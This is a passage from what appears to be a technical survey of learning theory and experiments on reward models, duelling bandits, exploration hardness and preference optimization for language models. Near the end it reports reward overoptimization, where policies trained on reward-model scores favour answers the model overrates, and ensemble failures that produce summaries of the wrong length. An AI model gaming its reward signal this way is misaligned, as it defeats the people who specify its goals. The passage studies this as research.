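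Regression in this setting gives the learner independent images with labels whose average depends only on the hidden state, and the learner must predict the average label for new images. Exploration requires it to find a small set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible. Golowich and colleagues construct families of these processes in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor larger than any chosen polynomial in the number of steps, actions and hidden states and in log|Φ|.

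#### A two-step example

Their proof assumes that learning parities with noise is hard. As in the parity problem from the section on hardness proofs, labels record whether a secret subset of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, but each label is now wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. "Hard" means that the time needed to find the subset grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

A simplified version of the construction has two steps and one hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner sees a random string and its noisy parity label, which is flipped if b = 1. It also sees an encrypted copy of b, so each observation determines b in principle. The learner then picks action 0 or 1, and action 1 flips the hidden bit. It then gets a new observation with a new string. To reach hidden state 0 reliably, the learner must work out b from the first observation.

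In regression, each observation comes with a label that agrees with b slightly more than half the time, with probability 1/2 + ε. Adding this label to the parity label, modulo 2, cancels b and leaves an ordinary noisy parity that is correct with probability 1/2 + 2δε. An exploring learner has no such label. It can add its two observations and its own action to cancel b, but the sum includes the noise from both observations and is correct with probability only 1/2 + 2δ².

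With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the advantage over guessing is 0.005 for regression and 0.0002 for exploration. Just detecting these advantages takes on the order of 40,000 samples for regression and 25 million for exploration. Under the assumption about noisy parities, the gap in computing time can be larger than any fixed polynomial.

In this two-step example, random actions already reach each state half the time, so the example separates regression only from a demanding version of exploration. The full proof uses longer processes in which random actions rarely reach some states. The proof is limited, however, because it requires regression to be easy only for data that the constructed processes could produce, not for every dataset that some decoder in Φ could explain.

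#### Making the oracle useless

A second construction gives the learner a regression oracle without counting the computation the oracle requires. Golowich and colleagues show that finding a policy with high reward can still take exponential time, unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. This result assumes that certain strong ciphers exist.

The construction is designed to leave the learner with no useful questions to ask. In the two-step example, the second hidden bit is 0 half the time whether the learner always plays 0 or always plays 1, so the learner finds out nothing about the hidden bit by comparing the observations that follow the two actions. The general construction extends this property to every fixed sequence of actions. It also makes the observations so hard to decode that the learner can't do better by reacting to them.

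Any labels the learner can efficiently produce are then almost unrelated to the hidden states, so a constant prediction is nearly optimal. A program that computes the average label could therefore replace the oracle. If the oracle made the problem easy, this program would too, which would break the cipher.

In these processes, some of the computational difficulty is in exploration, outside the regression oracle. The defence is therefore correct that assuming easy fitting reveals this separate difficulty, and the objection that everything hard has been moved into the oracle does not hold here.

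### Stronger oracles for multi-step problems

Rohatgi and Foster call the regression problem above one-context regression, because each label depends on one observation. In two-context regression, the label depends on the hidden states of two observations. They prove that an oracle for two-context regression is sufficient and necessary for exploration in block processes, under a mild condition on Φ.

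Two observations help because the learner can make its own labels. In the two-step example, it can label the observations before and after its action with that action. The action is 1 exactly when the two hidden bits differ, so predicting it from the two observations requires information about both bits.

But this regression problem has the same noise as exploration. Combining the observations with the action gives a parity that is correct with probability 1/2 + 2δ², as before. Here the stronger oracle does take over the computational difficulty that the weaker one left to the rest of the algorithm. The choice of oracle is not arbitrary, though, because Rohatgi and Foster also show how to solve two-context regression with any efficient exploration algorithm. Their method simulates a suitable process and combines the resulting policies into a predictor.

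Which oracle a learner needs also depends on how it interacts with the process. A simulator may let the learner return to an earlier observation and continue from there. Rohatgi and Foster show that with such resets, one-context regression is enough for block processes, under the same condition on Φ. They also consider low-rank processes, a broader family in which transition probabilities depend on a small number of features instead of a small number of hidden states. Under a cryptographic assumption, the analogue of one-context regression is not enough for that family, even with resets.

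| Problem | What one-context regression achieves |
|---|---|
| One step, observed rewards | Sufficient and necessary |
| Several steps, data already cover all states | Sufficient |
| Block process with deterministic transitions | Sufficient |
| Block process with random transitions | Necessary but not sufficient; two-context regression is both, under a mild condition |
| Block process with resets | Sufficient and nearly necessary, under the same condition |
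| Low-rank process with resets | The analogous oracle is not sufficient |

Golowich and colleagues point out that the choice of oracle determines whether we can see a difference in difficulty between deterministic and random block processes. Both look intractable without an oracle, because both include the difficulty of regression, and both look easy with a sufficiently powerful one.

### Language models and the cost of finding good answers

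A language model that writes one answer is on the easier side of this table in one respect, because adding a word to a partial answer has a known, deterministic result. But each partial answer is a separate state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the answer's length, while the sufficiency results assume that the number of hidden states is small.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much computation it takes to search such a large set of answers. They start from a pretrained base model and look for a policy that earns high reward without moving too far from that model, with a penalty of strength β for moving away. They measure computation by the number of answers the learner must sample. In the weaker version of their framework, the learner can sample only from the base model. In the stronger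 version, it can also sample from any policy in the class it is training.

Rewards are linear in known features of an answer, up to a constant for each prompt, so fitting them is a convex problem. Any remaining computational difficulty therefore comes from outside the reward oracle.

The main quantity is the coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy always gives one answer and the base model gives it once in a million samples, C is a million. With rewards between 0 and 1, C can't exceed e^(1/β), because the penalty stops the best policy from moving further from the base model.

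#### Why good coverage is necessary

Foster and colleagues prove that a learner must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples of order at least

min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C},

where d is the number of features. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the class. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, the first two terms are both about 70 billion, so a coverage coefficient of a million means on the order of a million samples.

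The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. The base model rarely produces this answer, and a policy in the class also rarely produces it unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search the d-dimensional space of directions, which takes exponentially many samples, or it can sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C samples.

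The computation is separate from the amount of feedback needed. Foster and colleagues cite the algorithm XPO, whose number of reward requests for a given accuracy grows only as d², regardless of coverage. In the hard example, a learner could compute the exact score of an answer it has seen and still be unable to find the best answer.

#### An algorithm that matches the bound

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, first draws many pairs of answers from the base model, then requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a way that the earlier pairs don't cover. It therefore requests few rewards even if it draws very many samples. The number of samples grows in proportion to C, apart from polynomial factors.

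In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear reward by least squares and collects more feedback. To pick an answer, it draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability that increases with its predicted reward. It ignores predicted rewards for answers unlike those in its data, so that a large overestimate can't dominate the choice. The algorithm compares two answers at a time, and Foster and colleagues write that it extends readily to preference feedback.

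Even after training, producing one answer from the final policy can take on the order of C samples from the base model. Foster and colleagues argue that some extra sampling of this kind is necessary. They prove that no method that explores only with policies from the trained class can both use little feedback and run in polynomial time, even with good coverage.

They also show that searching word by word can reduce the computation if the best policy can be written as a model that generates one word at a time. If the best policy makes each word of a 100-word answer twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 for each word but 2^100, or about 10³⁰, for the whole answer. Their bound for this method depends on the ratio for single words.

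Whether a base model has good coverage is an empirical question, as is whether a reward network fits well. Foster and colleagues cite studies that found favourable coverage in existing models for tasks of interest. An accurate reward network does not make up for poor coverage, so a theorem about long answers needs an assumption about each.

### The extra search in optimistic methods

Optimistic methods also have to search a confidence set, and a maximum-likelihood oracle doesn't perform that search. An algorithm can therefore make few requests for feedback and few calls to its fitting oracle but still be impractical because of a step that its theorem treats as a single operation.

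XPO shows that this search can be difficult even when the fitting is easy. It builds on direct preference optimization, which has a convex loss in the setting Foster and colleagues study if the squared loss is used on reward differences. XPO adds a bonus that encourages the policy to try new answers, which makes the loss nonconvex. According to Foster and colleagues, nobody knows whether this loss can be minimized in polynomial time, even when there are few possible answers. They say the same of value-incentivized preference optimization. Other active methods avoid this problem only by listing every possible answer.

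Even with a perfect fitting oracle, these methods must still carry out a search that may be intractable. The objection therefore understates their difficulty by assuming that all of it is in the fitting oracle.

### Fitting a policy instead of a reward

Direct preference optimization trains no separate reward network, so it might seem to avoid the reward oracle altogether. In fact, it fits a reward in a different form. For a penalty of strength β, the best policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to

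π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the base model. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π*(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)].

Every policy therefore implies a set of reward gaps. If β = 0.1 and a policy doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implied gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. Training adjusts the policy until its implied gaps fit the feedback.

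Foster and colleagues note that, with linear features, this is the same least-squares problem as fitting a linear reward to observed rewards. When the data are comparisons, it becomes the logistic problem from ordinary reward-network training. If the policy is a full neural network, the loss is again nonconvex in the network's weights, so a theorem that assumes exact minimization still assumes an oracle.

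The online version of the method alternates between this fit and sampling two answers from the current policy. It doesn't require a search for promising policies, but it also doesn't deliberately explore. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that the number of reward requests the method makes can grow like the smaller of C and e^(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. When coverage is poor, the method therefore uses human feedback to find answers that SpannerSampling would find by computation.

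These methods also change the realizability assumption: they assume that the class of policies contains π*, rather than that a class of reward functions contains the true reward. This can be a stronger requirement for a model that writes one word at a time. A simple reward function may score complete answers well, but the correct probability of the next word depends on the rewards of every possible way to finish the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100 words left, there are about 10^470 ways to finish. A network that could easily represent the reward may therefore be too small to represent the corresponding policy.

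## Bandit experiments with small trained networks

The regret proofs cover networks far wider than anyone builds, and the hardness proofs cover rewards designed to be hard to learn, so evidence about ordinary networks and rewards has to come from experiments. Several groups have used small trained networks in bandit algorithms, but they mostly measured decision regret, which depends on the exploration rule as well as the quality of the predictions.

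### Duels with synthetic rewards

Verma and colleagues tested their duelling algorithm on simulated clicks that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each round offered five options, each with five features chosen at random between −1 and 1. The reward for an option with features x was either 10(xᵀθ)² or cos(3xᵀθ), where θ was a random vector. The reward network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and every 20 rounds they trained it for 50 gradient steps on the past comparisons. They ran each experiment 20 times.

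Both versions of the algorithm had lower regret than three algorithms that assume a linear reward. The paper plots this result as curves, without listing final values, and describes the linear algorithms' regret as growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The ordering was the same with larger rewards.

Linear algorithms were bound to do poorly here, because both rewards are the same at x and −x, while a linear score changes sign. On randomly chosen pairs, the weights w and −w therefore fit the clicks equally well on average. Since the logistic loss is convex, no linear score can then fit better than a score of zero everywhere. A learner that picks its own pairs can break this symmetry, but the comparison still mainly shows that a network can represent a nonlinear function, and it doesn't measure how close the network's predictions come to f*.

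Clicks are also much noisier under the cosine reward than under the square reward. For a θ of typical length, the median gap between two random options under the square reward is about 4, and at that gap the better option wins 98% of the time. The square reward also often exceeds the range of −1 to 1 that the theorem assumes. The cosine reward stays in that range, and its average gap is about 0.8, at which the better option wins 69% of the time. So only the cosine experiment tests the algorithm on clicks as noisy as those in the theorem.

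Realizability is also doubtful. The paper defines its networks without bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the network's score but quadruples the square reward. If the code follows that definition and the inputs have different lengths, no network in the class matches the square reward exactly.

#### Departures from the theorem

The experiments and the proof use algorithms that differ in almost every component. The table uses λ = 1 and the cosine reward for the exploration multiplier.

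| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Width m | Of order 10⁴² for 1,000 comparisons | 50 |
| Features used for the exploration bonus | Gradients at the initial weights, divided by √m | Gradients at the current weights, not divided |
| Penalty | (m/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², or 25‖θ − θ₀‖² at width 50 | ‖θ‖² |
| Fit | A point where the gradient is exactly zero | 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds |
| Exploration multiplier | At least 7.9 | 1 |

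In the penalty row, θ stands for the network's weights. The experiment's penalty is 25 times weaker than the theorem's and pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting point θ₀. The features can also change during training because the algorithm recomputes the gradients at the current weights. The network may therefore have done well by learning features, which the theorem doesn't cover.

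The 7.9 comes from the theorem's formula with a failure probability of 5% and an effective dimension of zero, so the true multiplier would be larger. Leaving out the division by √m makes the bonus up to seven times larger for unfamiliar options, which partly offsets the small multiplier.

The paper reports only decision regret. Since the researchers chose the reward functions, they could also have computed the error in every predicted gap and compared it with the theorem's bound.

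#### A second test of the same algorithm

In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Park and Paik (2025) compared their method with the official code of Verma and colleagues. Their method bases exploration only on the features in the network's last layer, and gives more weight to comparisons whose outcome the network predicts with near certainty. On square, cosine and quadratic rewards with five features and five options, every variant of their method had lower regret than the earlier neural algorithm and the linear algorithms, over 20 random seeds.

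The competing method's designers ran the comparison, and unequal training may explain part of the difference. Their network took 20 gradient steps per round, or 400 over 20 rounds. The older algorithm took 50 over the same 20 rounds, if its official code follows the schedule in its paper.

Oh and colleagues also report some numbers for runs of 10,000 rounds with the square reward, which are easier to interpret beside the regret of choosing at random. The figures below for random choice are approximate and were calculated for five options, assuming that the experiment with 100 features also used five.

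| Features | Width | Average regret per round | Regret of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.05 ± 0.74 | 5.9 |

With five features, the network's regret was more than 90% lower than that of random choice, but with 100 features its average regret was still no better than random after 10,000 comparisons. Oh and colleagues cite both results as evidence of robustness because regret per round was falling, but a falling average is little evidence of usefulness while it remains at the level of random choice.

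The reward depends on a single direction in the feature space. With five features, a random starting direction has an overlap of about 0.45 with the correct one, so little search is needed. With 100 features, the overlap is 0.1. The two runs used different widths and different rules for choosing pairs, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of features. They do suggest that success with five features is weak evidence about what happens with the thousands of features in a language model.

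Oh and colleagues say that solving exactly for the last layer's weights is infeasible, so they use gradient descent instead. This seems too pessimistic, because with the hidden layers and comparison weights fixed, the problem is an ordinary logistic regression, which standard solvers can fit almost exactly. Training the hidden layers is the difficult part.

### Classification datasets turned into bandits

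Deb and colleagues tested their algorithms on six public datasets: covertype, fashion, MagicTelescope, mushroom, Plants and shuttle. In each round, the learner sees one item and picks one of K classes. It earns 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, so regret is the number of mistakes. The networks had 100 hidden units.

The researchers made the contexts harder by measuring the learner's accuracy on each class every 500 rounds and increasing the share of items from the class with the lowest accuracy. NeuFastCB, the version with logarithmic loss, had the lowest average regret over 20 runs on all six datasets. The other neural algorithms varied much more from run to run.

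This opponent is much weaker than the one in the theorem because it controls only how often each class appears, and items within a class still arrive at random. With K classes, it can make a class at most K times as common as under equal sampling. In Block and colleagues' smoothed setting, this means 1/σ is at most K if the base distribution samples the classes equally, so at most 2 for a dataset with two classes.

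The rewards are also deterministic, whereas the counterexample to the claimed logarithmic regret uses coin flips. In these datasets the item determines the correct class, so a network that fits every label may have learned something true, and its total loss can be close to zero. The experiments therefore cover the case most favourable to the theorem, without the label noise found in preference data. The theorem for NeuFastCB also excludes outcomes of exactly 0 or 1, which are the only outcomes in these experiments.

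The main experiments also leave out the random perturbation that the proof relies on. In an appendix, Deb and colleagues compare several perturbation strengths over ten runs and describe the regret as "more or less similar" with and without it, but they give only curves, not numbers. They add that it may be possible to construct a problem on which the unperturbed network does badly. The perturbation made no visible difference on these datasets, so the results are not evidence for the part of the proof that depends on it.

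#### Weakened baselines

Some of NeuFastCB's lead may come from how Deb and colleagues ran two competitors, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS. Both algorithms need the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per network weight. To save computation, the researchers kept only the matrix's diagonal, as the designers of both algorithms had done.

An earlier paper, *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), tested this shortcut by running both algorithms with the full matrix and with only its diagonal. In the synthetic experiments, the full matrix had 7,460 rows, or about 56 million entries, and using only the diagonal raised regret significantly. On the two datasets that Deb and colleagues also used, the shortcut clearly hurt performance for mushroom but did little harm for shuttle.

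Jia and colleagues proposed a way to explore that takes less computation. Before each refit, their algorithm adds fresh random noise to every past reward, then chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. Over 10,000 rounds with 50 features, it did about as well as NeuralUCB and NeuralTS with the full matrix. All the neural algorithms easily beat the linear ones on the synthetic rewards, which again were the same at x and −x. On real data, networks helped greatly on the mushroom and shuttle datasets but only a little on adult, where a linear model already does well.

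The synthetic rewards in this benchmark had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but were still much more informative than clicks. The difference between two observed rewards estimates the gap between the options' mean rewards with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the options are nearly equal, a single click is about as informative as an estimate of that gap with a standard deviation of 2, so it would take about 200 clicks to match one pair of observed rewards.

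These experiments also differ from the theorems in how settings are chosen. Jia and colleagues tried many settings for 1,000 rounds and continued only the best run. For NeuralUCB, Deb and colleagues searched 27 combinations of settings, with three values each for the penalty, exploration strength and step size. A regret bound applies to a single run whose settings the learner must choose in advance, and any mistakes made while trying other settings count toward the regret.

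### When more exploration hurts

A more recent benchmark, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025), shows that an imperfect fit can reverse the ranking of algorithms that theory predicts. It compares versions of Thompson sampling, which in each round draws a reward function at random, favouring functions that fit the data, and picks the option that the function scores highest. The "feel-good" version also favours functions that predict high rewards, which makes the learner explore more. For linear rewards with d features and exact random draws, this improves the regret bound from order d^(3/2)·√T to order d√T, the best possible rate.

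Exact draws are impractical for a network, so Anand and Liaw approximated them with Langevin Monte Carlo, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. Each round of training starts from the previous round's final weights.

The feel-good version generally did better than plain Thompson sampling with linear and logistic models, as the theory suggests. With neural networks on six real datasets, it tended to do worse, and in several cases its performance deteriorated very quickly. Errors in the random draws may explain this, since larger bonuses helped when the draws were accurate but hurt when those errors dominated.

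The benchmark doesn't include SquareCB or MinMaxDB, which need only point predictions, so it can't show whether they tolerate imperfect fits better.

### Training without starting again

An online oracle has to update as comparisons arrive, and refitting on all past data comes to require a lot of computation. Even on Verma and colleagues' schedule of 50 full passes every 20 rounds, refitting would process about 125 million comparisons over 10,000 rounds, counting repeats, while a single online pass would process 10,000. Jia and colleagues say that training on the whole history in every round takes too much computation to be practical, and they leave online gradient descent to future work.

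Continuing to train from the current weights takes less compute than retraining from random weights, but it can make the network generalize worse. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks reached about the same training loss as networks trained on all the data from random weights, but were less accurate on new images. An offline regression oracle's guarantee is about error on new samples, so this difference could determine whether a network qualifies as one.

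Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies all the weights by a number below one and adds a little random noise before training resumes. In several settings this removed the loss of accuracy and still took less training than starting from scratch.

Longer sequences of tasks can do more damage. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. In one test, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. They call this loss of plasticity, meaning the network gets worse at learning anything new. They largely prevented it with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used hidden units to new random weights.

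*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) presents a simpler remedy, which is to penalize the distance between the current weights and the initial ones. This reduced the loss of plasticity more consistently than the other methods tested. The duelling theorem uses the same kind of penalty for a different reason, but the accompanying experiments penalized the weights' distance from zero instead.

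These studies used image labels, and Dohare and colleagues' tasks changed what the network had to learn. In an oracle theorem, f* stays fixed and only the mix of inputs may change, so the damage could be smaller. The results show that continued training can fail in ways that a regret bound would have to exclude, but they don't measure a reward network's prediction regret.

### A direct test of the assumption

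Since decision regret can be low when predictions are poor, and high when they are good, a direct test would measure the predictions themselves.

An experimenter could use a reward network with known random weights as the true reward, scaled so that reward gaps stay between −3 and 3. The learner would be a second network with the same architecture but different starting weights, so realizability would hold by construction. In each round, the learner would predict the outcome of a pair, receive a click simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, and update. The experimenter would then add (ŷ − f*)² to a running total.

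The weaker version of the online regression assumption bounds this total, and the experimenter can compute it without finding the best function in F. The experimenter could also record the learner's prediction regret against f*, which is the learner's logistic loss minus that of the true reward network.

The runs would need to be long. Suppose the total squared error has one part that grows like √T and another that stays at 0.01 per round forever:

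| Rounds | √T alone | √T plus 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 1,316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The two cases look similar at 1,000 rounds, and with a different constant in front of √T they could still look similar at 10,000. By a million rounds they differ by a factor of 11. Failing to detect a permanent error of 0.01 would mean missing the failure that matters most for the theorem, because such an error allows decision regret to grow in proportion to T.

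The choice of pairs matters as much as the length of the run. Independent pairs would test the offline assumption, while pairs chosen by MinMaxDB would test the network under the conditions in which a duelling learner uses its oracle. For a harsher test, the experimenter could generate 100 candidate pairs each round and present the one on which the current prediction is furthest from f*. The weaker assumption allows inputs chosen this way.

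Each of these tests could compare a network that restarts from random weights, one that continues from its current weights, and one that takes a single gradient step per click. A linear reward with a convex fit would check the procedure, because the theory already predicts how the error should fall in that case. The tests should also use many true reward networks and report the worst result, since an average could hide failures.

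If the total error kept growing in proportion to T, that would be strong evidence against the assumption for that architecture and training method. Slower growth would support it only for the rewards, inputs and run lengths tested.

No published study appears to have run this test on a reward network. Verma and colleagues and Oh and colleagues came closest. Both used Bradley-Terry clicks and known rewards, but they reported decision regret, and their rewards were formulas instead of members of the network class. An ordinary laptop could run the test on a small network. A network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has about 2,800 weights, so a million rounds with one gradient step each would take roughly 30 billion arithmetic operations.

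## Measurements of reward models built on language models

The test at the end of the previous section would also work on a reward model with billions of weights, but published studies of such models mostly measure other things, such as how often the model picks the right answer, whether its confidence matches the outcomes, or how well a policy performs after training on the model's scores.

A poor result on these measures can have four causes. Training may have stopped at a worse fit than the theorems assume. There may be too few comparisons to determine the reward. The model may be scoring answers unlike those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. Finally, people may not choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Only the first is a failure of gradient descent itself. Distribution shift still counts against a network used as an online oracle, because that oracle's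 guarantee covers inputs of every kind, but not against one used as an offline oracle. Researchers can attribute a poor result to one cause only if their design rules out the other three, and few designs do.

### How engineers train a reward model

Engineers start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a scalar head that outputs one number. They then minimize the logistic loss on a fixed set of comparisons. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models this way. Their largest dataset combined 270,000 comparisons labelled by the language model GPT-4o with 80,000 from existing preference datasets. For most of this data, f* describes GPT-4o's choices, so we would learn little about people's choices even from a perfect fit.

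Researchers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that more passes sometimes help, and eight of their 18 best models were trained for two passes.

A single pass resembles the online setting because the network predicts each outcome before training on it. The sum of its losses is therefore the predictor's total loss in the definition of prediction regret. Regret also depends on the total loss of the best function in F, which remains unknown. The comparisons arrive in random order, so even a very low total loss would be evidence only about independent data, not about pairs that a learner or an opponent chose.

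Training for a single pass deliberately departs from the maximum-likelihood assumption. A network with eight billion weights could probably fit all 350,000 labels exactly, including the noise, and engineers stop early to avoid this. The proofs need only a likelihood as high as that of f*, which early stopping might achieve, but one can't tell from a loss curve whether it does. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, for instance, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) stopped training a reward model once its loss reached 0.3. The true reward would have that loss if the better answer won 91% of the time on every pair. If it won only 69% of the time, the true reward's loss would be 0.62, and a training loss of 0.3 would mean that the model had fitted a lot of noise.

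### Accuracy on a benchmark

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and succeeds if the correct answer scores highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The top-ranked model in the paper has eight billion weights and averaged 84.1 across six categories. Its scores ranged from 66.3 for following precise instructions to 98.4 for staying on topic.

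These scores can't be converted into squared error or regret because a model can rank answers correctly while its probabilities are far off, like the overconfident predictor in the first section. The benchmark's labels also mark which answer is correct, usually after a check by people or programs, while f* is how often people prefer that answer. A model that matched f* exactly would therefore lose points wherever people tend to prefer a confidently stated wrong answer.

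In one category, Ties, credit depends on the size of the gaps between a model's scores. Each question, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, has several right answers, and a model earns credit if its gap between right and wrong answers exceeds its largest gap among the right ones. The test compares the model's gaps only with each other, not with how often people choose each answer.

The controlled experiments are more informative about oracles than the ranking of models. Malik and colleagues trained several networks with the same Llama 3.1 architecture on the same combined data, but from different starting weights. The best run from the original pretrained weights averaged 64.9, while starting from a version already trained to follow instructions gave 72.8.

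Both runs used the same function class, comparisons and labels, so the difference must come from training. Either the runs reached different likelihoods, which would be optimization error, or many functions fit the data about equally well and the starting weights determined which one training found. Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the two training losses would help.

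Changing the data had a similarly large effect. A Qwen model with seven billion weights scored 63.7 when trained on 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, 64.5 when trained on the smaller dataset of 80,000, and 73.3 when trained on both. The smaller dataset added only about 30% more comparisons, so the gain probably came from covering more kinds of answers.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, the first answer wins 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins and average the absolute differences between each bin's average prediction and its observed win rate, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

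Calibration comes closer than accuracy to what the theorems require. Let p̂ be the predicted win probability, p the true one, and c(p̂) the average true probability over all pairs that receive the prediction p̂. Then

E[(p̂ − p)²] = E[(p̂ − c(p̂))²] + E[(c(p̂) − p)²].

Apart from sampling noise, the squared calibration error is a lower bound on the mean squared error on the left, because it measures only the gap between p̂ and c(p̂). With ten options, the duelling theorem guarantees nothing once the typical error in win probability reaches seven percentage points, so a lasting calibration error of that size on the learner's own pairs would make the theorem's bound useless.

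A low calibration error proves much less, because it leaves out the second term on the right. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies models that score the individual steps of a solution, notes that a predictor can get zero calibration error by always returning the dataset's average. For comparisons, that means always predicting 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates calibration on a dataset that contains every pair in both orders, so this predictor would be perfectly calibrated there, even though it is off by 19 percentage points for a pair that the better answer wins 69% of the time.

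Two studies from 2026 report figures, but for models that learn ordered quality grades instead of Bradley-Terry rewards:

- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a calibration error of 26.7% for a baseline with 32 billion weights, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its own method. It groups the grades into bad, normal and good, and compares them with labels verified by GPT-4o and people.
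- *WildReward* (2026) gives an error below 3%, after using half of the test data to fit two numbers that convert score gaps into probabilities.

Neither study compares predictions with how often people choose each answer. The rescaling in *WildReward* could be part of an oracle, since an oracle may correct its own scale. But the rescaling needs new labels for the pairs the learner will use it on, and those pairs change whenever the policy changes.

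*CHARM* (2025) uses human choices more directly. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, to estimate how often each language model should beat another. Reward models overrate some language models' answers relative to these win rates. These errors remain after averaging over many prompts, so noisy labels can't explain them. They could come from a poor fit or from training data that covers those language models' styles badly.

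*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibration" in another sense. It calls reward models "typically miscalibrated" because their scores don't increase evenly with an answer's rank among 100 answers to the same prompt. True rewards needn't increase evenly either, so this result isn't evidence against the oracle assumption.

### Same training, different rewards

Retraining a model with a different random seed shows how much of its reward function the data determine. In the most thorough study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and three billion weights. The five differed only in their random seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then trained each one as a reward model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models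 per task and size.

On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models performed similarly. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarization task (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on a dialogue task (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, in both tasks and at every model size.

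Reward models can pick different answers with little loss in reward. Among 16 answers with normally distributed rewards, the best exceeds the second best by only about half a standard deviation on average, so small errors often change which answer is picked. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found that models with a different pretraining seed gave the chosen answers significantly lower rewards than the model that chose them did. Models that shared its pretraining seed gave those answers higher rewards than models with a different seed did, which suggests that much of the error comes from the pretrained features.

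This disagreement could arise without any optimization error, because even a perfect maximum-likelihood solver has to pick among functions that fit the comparisons equally well. Some runs may still have fitted better than others, since runs with equal accuracy can differ in likelihood. Differences in the comparisons or the preference model can't explain the disagreement, because both were the same for all 25 runs. The study also shows that similar performance on familiar pairs doesn't determine the rewards of new answers.

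#### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee and colleagues report a newer result that looks similar but probably has a different cause. They scored the same answers with ten reward models based on Gemma-2B, trained on about 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 in each of four benchmark categories. Part of this variance could be harmless, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions. They therefore also measured the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, which varied substantially across the models too.

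Disagreement among reward models gives a lower bound on their error, even when the true reward is unknown. If ten models' predictions of a reward gap have sample variance v, their mean squared error is at least 0.9v. With v = 4, the root-mean-square error would be at least 1.9. If the true gap were 0.8, an error of 1.9 would move the predicted win probability from 69% to either 25% or 94%.

According to the paper's appendix, the ten models it describes as independently trained are linear heads on one shared network. The researchers trained the network with a single head, then froze it, added nine more heads and trained all ten together. With frozen features the loss is convex, and each head has only 2,048 weights to fit to 50,000 comparisons. Unless the features are redundant or the heads can separate the data perfectly, only one set of weights minimizes the loss, so exact optimization would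 make all ten heads identical.

The heads also seem to have been trained on the same batches, since training minimized the sum of their losses. They therefore most likely disagree because training stopped while their random starting weights still affected the result. That would be optimization error in a problem that standard solvers can solve, so the disagreement shouldn't count as evidence that large networks fail as oracles.

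#### Errors that all the models share

Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble and trained policies on its scores. Ensembles did better than single models, especially if their members had different pretraining seeds, but some failures remained. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. The ensemble's members overrated the same kinds of answers, so disagreement among them did not reveal these failures.

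### Reward under optimization pressure

Training a policy on a reward model's scores changes which answers the model scores and favours those it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which supplied the labels and served as the true reward. As the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point grew, its gold reward initially rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. The researchers found no equally clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data.

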